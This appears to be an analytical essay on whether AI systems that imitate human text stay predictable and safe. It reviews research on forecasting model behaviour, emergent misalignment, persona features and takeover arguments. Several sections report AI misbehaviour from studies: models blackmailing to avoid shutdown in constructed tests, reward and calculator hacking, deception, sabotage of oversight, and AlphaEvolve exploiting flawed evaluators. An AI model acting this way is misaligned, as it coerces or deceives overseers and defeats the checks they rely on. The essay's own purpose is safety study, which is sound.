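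Foreseeing a result protects people only if their description of the result includes everything they care about. In chess it does, because every legal move is harmless and only the result matters. By contrast, the engineer can be confident that the program's measured running time will fall, but either caching or tampering with the clock would make it fall. Similarly, a client may be certain that a builder will pass the inspection without knowing whether he will do good work or bribe the inspector.

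The best case for relying on it is that overseers can restrict what a system is able to do. If a program runs on a computer with no network connection, the engineer doesn't have to predict which messages it would have sent. Arbital adds that we may be surer of a capable agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goals. Most goals need energy and equipment, for example, so overseers have some idea of what to restrict. But the people who build the restrictions still have to foresee the means a system could use to get around them.

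### How well people and models forecast behaviour

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim about Deep Blue to prediction without a machine's help. Several studies since 2025 have measured how well people and machines can predict what a language model will do.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, with a bonus for good predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to expect the model to choose as they would. Those with more experience of AI did no better, and participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately. This is evidence against assuming that a finished assistant behaves like a typical person. It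 is weaker evidence against premise 2, because the same predictions would have been accurate if GPT-4o had chosen as people do.

Reading a model's explanations may make an overseer feel far better prepared while only slightly improving their predictions of its behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a model's answer to a yes/no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and asked them to guess its answer to an altered version, such as "Do some birds fly?" They were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanation and 63.4% with it, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

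Other models seem to make better use of explanations, at least on simple tasks. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then had five other models predict their answers for slightly different cases. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of their errors. But roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

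The results are worse for mistakes and unusual behaviour, which an overseer most needs to foresee. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models' explanations of such behaviour on open-ended prompts. Ordinary explanations didn't help any of five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

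A forecaster can also learn from behaviour without relying on explanations. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to make predictions from a single reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The forecasters predicted how often the model would give the same answer again and which parts of the prompt the answer depended on. They beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same traces, and by estimate used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But they need a trace from the model attempting the task first, so they predict how stable its behaviour is more than what new thing it might do.

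In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared ways to predict how 12 models would behave on nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and reward hacking. They scored each prediction by its correlation with how often the model misbehaved, or succeeded, in different situations. A model's own account of what it would do scored +0.04, or +0.24 if it saw the exact test questions. Asking what AI agents in general would do, again with the questions shown, did about as well, at +0.28. An outside model that read the target model's past results scored about +0.3. The average measured behaviour of other models scored best, at +0.53.

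Results varied widely around that average. Other models' behaviour predicted where a model would hack its rewards very well (+0.89), but was useless on one test of whether agents break the policies they were given (−0.09). The value of watching other models therefore depends on how similarly models tend to behave. The researchers also chose all of these behaviours beforehand, and predicting where a known kind of misbehaviour will be common is easier than thinking of a new kind.

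The most direct way to predict a model's behaviour is to run it before release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often these replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at data from its real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

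Across several GPT-5 releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. It was harder to predict how common each behaviour would be. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 real replies, 21 times the predicted 1.7. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

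Unlike the other methods, simulation can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking by running an automated audit on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, but they did this in retrospect and report no other such case. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Statistical methods such as those in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) can estimate the probability of rarer outputs, but someone has to specify what to look for. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with a tool that none of those users had.

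## Whether familiar human tactics are safe

Human text includes many accounts of fraud, blackmail, sabotage and seizures of power, as well as fiction in which AI systems turn on their makers. A model that imitated this text perfectly would sometimes use the same tactics, and its overseers might recognise every one of them. Premise 3, that familiar strategies are safe enough, therefore depends on when a model resorts to these tactics and whether the defences people developed against each other also work against software.

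### One character out of many

To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a base model has to keep track of what each person in it wants and believes, so it learns to simulate characters, or personas. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

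When developers train a model to answer request x with y, they can therefore expect the Assistant to become more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might have.

The rule also predicts that training on the same answer can have different effects in different contexts. A programmer who puts security holes in code without being asked is probably malicious or incompetent, while one who does it on request is following instructions. Researchers have found that training a model on the same insecure code makes it misbehave broadly when the user didn't ask for insecure code, but not when the user did.

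Some of the Assistant's traits seem to come from fiction. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a rogue AI in takeover stories. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal.

Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Researchers can break this activity down into features, which are directions that each correspond roughly to a concept. Features from the base model mostly keep their meaning after later training. Some are active on text in which people are secretive or sycophantic, and strengthening those features makes the Assistant secretive or sycophantic too. Marks and colleagues caution that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case this evidence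 would overstate how much carries over.

They infer that dangerous behaviour will probably come from familiar traits, such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, rather than alien drives. Developers would then know roughly what to look for. They could use examples of human deception to build a detector for deception in the model's internal activity, and run it before release. If this is right, it is good support for premise 3, because harmful behaviour would have causes that overseers can name and test for.

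### How narrow training brings out a bad character

A model can develop a bad character without anyone intending it. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers after they trained it on insecure code written in response to 6,000 coding requests. This effect, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI and found that training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also causes it.

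They tested the retrained models on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour. When a GPT-4o model that had learned to give bad car maintenance advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. These are well-known crimes, but few overseers would think to check for them after a model was trained on bad advice about cars.

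Wang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They picked ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona", is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models.

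Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning it sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that the bad character was already represented in the model and easy to select. Just 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

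It is less clear what happens when a model learns to cheat on realistic tasks. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. However, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as an example of misspecified rewards producing emergent misalignment. Either way, a model that learns to cheat may also learn to hide it, which makes a familiar tactic harder to catch.

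Vetter and colleagues looked in human text for the source of these bad characters. They trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice in the same fields. In one model, strengthening a single feature, without any training on harmful advice, raised the rate to 62%.

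They searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Most of these features concerned gaining power and control, and treating ethical limits as obstacles. Training the models on the documents didn't reliably make them misbehave, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. This could be because the question-and-answer format shows an assistant behaving badly, which would fit the persona selection model, or because of something about text that language models write. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

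Emergent misalignment affects a model's answers to some questions much more than others, and this pattern is partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This might give overseers some warning if they have thought of the question.

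### Stories about AI and the blackmail tests

If an assistant draws on characters from its training text, stories about rogue AI could make real AI systems more dangerous. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varying how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%.

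According to an online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, removing most of the text about AI from the training data also made the models less misaligned, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI has some effect. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences without eliminating them. Further training on harmless material then moved misalignment back towards its earlier rates. A developer who relies only on the last stage of training to produce good behaviour may therefore lose some of it when a customer adapts the model for another purpose.

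These models are small, and a misalignment score is not the same as a harmful act. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* came closer to real conduct. It placed models from several developers in fictional workplaces, with tools and with pressures that made harmful actions attractive. A model might learn, for example, that engineers were about to shut it down and that it could blackmail someone to prevent this. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs in one version. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, points out that this rate is for one constructed situation and doesn't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

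In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later investigated why Anthropic's models had done this. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than some part of the later training accidentally rewarding such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, which taught models little about how to behave when they could act through tools. In the blackmail test, a model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in stories usually do.

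Two of their results fit this explanation well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though the safety training were attached to one character. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about admirable AIs also reduced misbehaviour significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

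Kutasov and colleagues tried the most obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples, but needed only one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with positive stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

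These results are encouraging for premise 3, because developers recognised a familiar kind of harm, found a plausible cause and greatly reduced it. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), other researchers reran the published blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios, and none of the models they tried committed the harmful act.

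But the scenarios are now public, and a model can do well on them without being trustworthy elsewhere. The researchers behind the rerun say a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. More directly, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on situations much like the test, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Learning not to blackmail in one kind of story evidently doesn't remove the other bad behaviour a model has learned from people.

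### Whether the characters will last

We can expect a human-like Assistant to pose recognisable dangers only if the Assistant's character accounts for nearly everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of opinions about whether it does. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after a fictional monster) that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might stop.

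One of their experiments counts against the simplest form of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability problem, which Claude prefers, and planning to poison a city's water, which it strongly prefers to avoid. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads", which would lead to the probability problem, 88% of the time, and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. Later training had therefore changed the model's predictions even for text that the Assistant doesn't write. This could mean that the underlying model has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes.

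Marks and colleagues also explain how a system could deceive a user without any of the characters it simulates being deceptive. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a liar, or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020. A lie detector would find nothing wrong in the second case, even though the model as a whole would be withholding information it has. The harm would be familiar, but it wouldn't come from a recognisable trait that an audit could find.

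They expect that much larger amounts of later training will create more opportunities for agency that doesn't belong to any character. They think this is more likely if developers train models for work no person does, such as reading industrial sensors directly or running hundreds of factories at once. But later training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression is that the persona selection model didn't get worse at predicting what assistants do. They find it plausible that it will stay as useful as it is now, but also that it will become much less useful.

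The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for current systems but argues that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI). At present, a character can influence both the options a model generates and the ones it chooses. If a robot is fetching coffee and a baby is in the way, a model playing a friendly character won't generate the option of kicking the baby aside, and would reject it if it came up. This works because human text makes clear what a kind person thinks about kicking babies.

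No text shows what a kind superintelligence thinks about choices that people can't yet understand. The essay illustrates this with invented words, asking what a very virtuous Claude of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". A model that became superintelligent through reinforcement learning would have to extend its character to such questions, and it would do so very differently from the way people learn and reflect. Few people would choose to develop their own values by endlessly solving programming and maths problems while being rewarded and punished. The essay concludes that the resulting values would differ from those that people would have reached, and that even a small difference could be disastrous in a system that powerful.

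Commenters on the essay make several good objections. One expects a model's motives to persist as it becomes more capable, because there is no moment when it discovers that it is superintelligent and has to guess how to behave. This commenter worries about a character that only appears virtuous, or that suppresses its resentment until it no longer needs to care what humans think. Such a character would have been bad all along, and earlier tests could in principle have found it. Another commenter points out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Another objection is that developers only need trustworthy AIs that can do research at about human level, which could then work on the harder problem.

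I doubt that evidence from current models could decide this, because the disagreement is about how models' character changes across levels of ability that nobody has observed.

 For the typicality argument, the practical consequence is that premise 3 has its best support for systems near today's level of ability.

### Known tactics and known countermeasures

Even if every dangerous tactic stays recognisable, premise 3 also requires the defences against those tactics to work. There is a good case that they will, since companies separate the person who requests a payment from the one who approves it, auditors look for missing money, and police know how blackmail works. Developers can also test and monitor a model in ways that no employer can with staff. They can put it through ten thousand simulated temptations before deployment, record everything it does afterwards, and look for signs of deception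 in its internal workings. A successful correction to the model also reaches every copy that receives the update.

Many of these defences, however, depend on people working slowly. Suppose a dishonest bookkeeper makes three false payments a day, and a monthly audit catches him after 20 working days and 60 payments. An agent that makes three a minute reaches 60 in 20 minutes. To catch it by then, the company would have to audit every 20 minutes. Software can do that for payments, where the records are clear and banks can sometimes reverse a transfer. Checking that often is much harder when a person has to judge whether a contract is fair or an accusation is true.

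Other defences depend on people being separate from one another. If two managers must approve each payment, and each independently approves 1% of fraudulent ones, one fraudulent payment in 10,000 will get through. If the managers are two copies of one model with the same information, they may make the same mistakes, and the rate could be as high as one in 100. Copies also make it easier to fake agreement. A volunteer who maintains free software might resist pressure from one stranger to accept a harmful change, but give in when many apparently unconnected people ask for it. Using fake identities to create such pressure is an old tactic, but one person can keep up only a limited number of them convincingly. A large number of agents could keep up far more, while the volunteer would have no more time than before.

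Breadth of skill removes another obstacle, the need to recruit accomplices. A large fraud may need an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer, and any of them might refuse, demand money or go to the police. A model that has learned all three professions can do the work alone, so that protection would be gone even if each part of the fraud were familiar to specialists in that field.

Punishment also may not deter models as it deters people. Laws work partly because people fear prison, and it is unclear what would have the same effect on a model. In the blackmail tests, models misbehaved partly because they were threatened with shutdown.

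Familiar tactics may still fail, because defenders can also use fast, numerous and broadly skilled systems. But these traits make a defence's record against people weak evidence of how it will perform against AI agents. For some tactics, the record is poor even against people. Coups are familiar, for example, and many have succeeded. Cohen and Hutter's observation that no human has ever controlled all of humanity is reassuring about what imitators will attempt, but human would-be rulers also needed armies and officials who could refuse to obey. Premise 3 is therefore reasonable for limited harms that overseers can quickly detect and reverse, but doubtful for harms that they can't.

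### Motives unlike human ones

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that unfamiliar motives might be safe, in a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, and expect a superintelligence with such drives to take over and create a world that is worthless to people. Carlsmith notes that models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. He still thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will be strange, but he disputes that this strangeness leads to disaster.

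His main reason is that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting a shutdown or seizing power, not one they would trust to run the universe. An AI that wants some long-term outcome has a reason to seek power, even if it wants exactly what people want. Whether it acts on that reason depends on how satisfied it is with its legitimate options, how averse it is to the means of taking over, and how much it fears failing. These factors could easily outweigh a small amount of ambition, especially if overseers have left the AI few ways to seize power.

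Carlsmith puts most weight on aversion to the means. Someone who refuses to lie may do so even if refusing now will lead to five lies later. An AI could reject rogue actions in the same way, by judging whether each action is acceptable instead of calculating its consequences. The concepts it uses needn't match human ones in every case. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use even though people can fool them with altered pictures that wouldn't fool a human.

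Carlsmith acknowledges that this reply has limits. An AI that pursues a goal hard enough may look for a harmful route that its prohibitions don't quite cover. If it won't lie, for example, it might find a way to take power without saying anything false. An AI with ideal human principles would have this problem too, so making the AI more human-like wouldn't by itself solve it. However, strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will apply its principles in a new situation, which brings back the difficulty with premise 2. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such an AI would reject the chance to take power, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this once AIs are smarter than people. If developers have to rely on it, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

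## Rare outputs brought out by selection, search and volume

Premise 4 is that if a model's single outputs are typical, the whole deployed system will behave typically. This can be false even if the model doesn't change. An imitator that matches human text perfectly still gives some probability to strategies that people almost never use, so anyone who samples enough outputs will eventually get one.

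### How often a rare output turns up

Suppose each output has a probability p of containing some rare trick, and so lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them lack the trick with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of getting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a probability p of one in a million of producing a trick on each independent draw, the chance of seeing it at least once is 0.1% in a thousand draws, 63% in a million and 95% in three million. When p is small, the chance over n draws is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of times the trick appears.

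How much a rare output matters depends on what people do with the outputs. In the invented figures for the engineer's speed test, people cheat by signalling the finish too early once in 100,000 attempts, and an ideal imitator would do the same. If 100,000 companies each ask for one faster program, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them receives the cheat. Nearly all the others get caching or something similar. If a single company instead draws 100,000 programs and keeps the one with the shortest measured time, the chance that the batch contains a cheat is still 63%. But if it does, the cheat has the best time, so the company uses it.

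Producing a large volume of outputs can be enough to cause harm when a single rare output can do the damage, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records. Nobody has to want or recognise that output. If the harm would take many outputs working together, a single odd one among ordinary ones will usually do no harm. Selection can change this by discarding the ordinary outputs.

### Forecasting what volume will bring

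A test too small to catch a rare failure can still help a developer forecast it, because a request that gets a harmless answer in the test may have a small, measurable chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. If the i-th request has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure across n requests is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), and a few unusual requests can account for most of it.

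The method extrapolates from the worst requests in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that −ln(−ln Q(n)) often rises in a straight line with ln n. When it does, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the surprisal of the worst one, −ln Q(n), by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for 100,000. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test.

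They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and the method made them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values. They also wrote 100,000 different sets of setup instructions for an assistant and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in forecasting the worst probability on these questions was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

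These are good results for so little data, and they give overseers some protection against rare outputs that are likely to appear at high volume. But the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the requests in both came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt. A forecast based on ten data points is also sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

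### Keeping the best of many outputs

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n outputs, scores each one and keeps the highest scorer. To work out how far this moves the result from the model's own distribution, give each possible output a rank u, the probability that a single draw would score lower. For one draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence from the model is then

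KL(best-of-n || model) = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) ln[n·u^(n−1)] du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 3.6 nats for 100 draws, 8.2 nats for 10,000 and 12.8 nats for a million.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a score that prefers 1. Even if best-of-n always output 1, it would be only ln 2 (about 0.69) nats from the model, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one, as is usual for long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to models with continuous outputs, such as image generators.

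A related limit, which is easier to apply, is that selecting from n draws can make any particular strategy at most n times more likely. The program can keep only outputs it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given output at least once is at most n times its probability. A strategy with a surprisal of s nats needs about e^s draws, so each extra nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. Ten thousand draws reach strategies at about 9 nats. A strategy at 50 nats would take about 5 × 10²¹ draws, which is more than anyone could run.

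This supports the typicality argument. If the model almost never produces a strategy, blind selection, in which no draw uses the results of earlier ones, won't find it. But a shift of 8.2 nats can matter a great deal, because selection concentrates it on whatever the score measures. If a trick appears on average once in 10,000 outputs and always gets the best score, a program that keeps the best of 10,000 outputs has a 63% chance of keeping one that uses the trick.

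*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, changes with repeated sampling. For coding tasks, coverage is the same as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, covered 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in public code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

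Repeated sampling helped a lot, but only on problems that a model could occasionally solve. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every SWE-bench problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Instead 44% remained unsolved, so its chance on many problems must have been well under 1%. The Pythia models, which may have seen less code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 samples.

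### Search that builds on its own results

The logarithmic limit disappears if each round of sampling starts from the output selected in the last round. Suppose a much faster program needs five changes, and the model independently proposes each of them 1% of the time. A single draw contains all five with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so blind selection would need about ten billion draws. But if a test script checks every draw, keeps the first version that is faster and prompts the model to improve it, each change takes at most about 100 draws on average, and the whole search takes at most about 500.

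The surprisals add up across rounds because the model answers a new prompt each time. One batch of 10,000 draws reaches about 9.2 nats. Ten rounds of 1,000 draws use the same number of draws and can reach about 6.9 nats each, or 69 in total. This works only if the score rises along the way. If the program becomes faster only once all five changes are in place, the first four don't improve the score, so the search can't select for them and is again unguided.

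Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that runs this kind of search with the company's Gemini models. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores programs. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its database and gives them to a language model, which writes modified versions for the evaluator to score. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked programs that work correctly enter the database for use in later rounds, and the system deliberately keeps some variety among them.

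Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They usually had the language model write programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a good packing of shapes, instead of writing down the object itself. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single call to the language model could therefore start a search that took little compute and went through millions of candidates, none of them sampled from the model. A program typical of the model's output, the kind of code any competent programmer would write, might still find an object that nobody has ever written down.

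AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 but requires complex numbers. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic transformed it into one that uses only rational coefficients. They noted that other researchers had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve's. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the other operations to 204 additions, subtractions and scalings, but did not claim that the method runs faster on a real computer.

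On most of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve only rediscovered the best known solution, but it improved on several. Georgiev and colleagues think it excels at finding constructions that were already within reach but had been missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too much time and effort. They say it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The five-change example would lead us to expect this, since every step has to be something the model proposes fairly often. This supports the typicality argument only a little, because a dangerous strategy could also be a new combination of standard ideas that nobody had taken the trouble to find.

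The search also depends heavily on how it scores candidates. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of the contacts, because it rewarded near misses. Other researchers have built open-source systems like AlphaEvolve. *GigaEvo* (2025) slightly improved on one of AlphaEvolve's packing results, but only matched the existing record of 840 for how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 12 dimensions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

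People still contribute a good deal. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but experts in the field got much better results than other users. In one case AlphaEvolve made little progress until the researchers told it what size of solution was possible, and then it immediately found solutions close to that size. The specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An overseer can expect some warning from this work if the people doing it are trustworthy.

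For the typicality argument, the most worrying observation is that AlphaEvolve sometimes cheated. When an evaluator checked only at certain points a condition that should have held everywhere, the search found objects that passed the check without meeting the condition. It also exploited evaluators that relied on cheap language models to make judgments. The search didn't retrain the language model to do this. The evaluator gave high scores to programs that exploited its flaws, and the search kept them and built on them. (The Gemini models had already been through later training, so this doesn't show what the same search would do with a pure imitator.)

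### Repeated attempts at open problems

Mathematical proof is nearly ideal for selection, because software can check a proof written in a formal language with very little risk of error. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult. A system had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and its proof had to pass a checker designed to resist cheating.

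In the main test, each of five models made one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. Each attempt was a search, since the agent could write part of a proof, read the errors and revise it. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, Problem 1, during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

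They then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different agent software. Over all attempts, it resolved five of the 68.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
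| Problem 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the main test, and resolved two and a half times as many conjectures. Some of the gain came from trying again and some from giving each attempt a larger budget. Each of the three additional successes cost more than $300, so repeating the original test might not have found any of them.

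Another 56 conjectures received between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and every attempt failed. A few failures on one conjecture are weak evidence that Astra could almost never resolve it, since even with a 20% chance per attempt it would fail three times in a row about half the time. The combined failures are stronger evidence. If all 56 conjectures had the same chance of success per attempt, 172 failures would make any chance above about 1.7% unlikely. As with SWE-bench, the chances seem very uneven: Astra could resolve a few conjectures every time and many almost never.

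Other efforts soon went further. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page from the research organisation Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The 172 failures therefore show how one model performed with particular software and budgets, and were a poor guide to what AI would do two months later.

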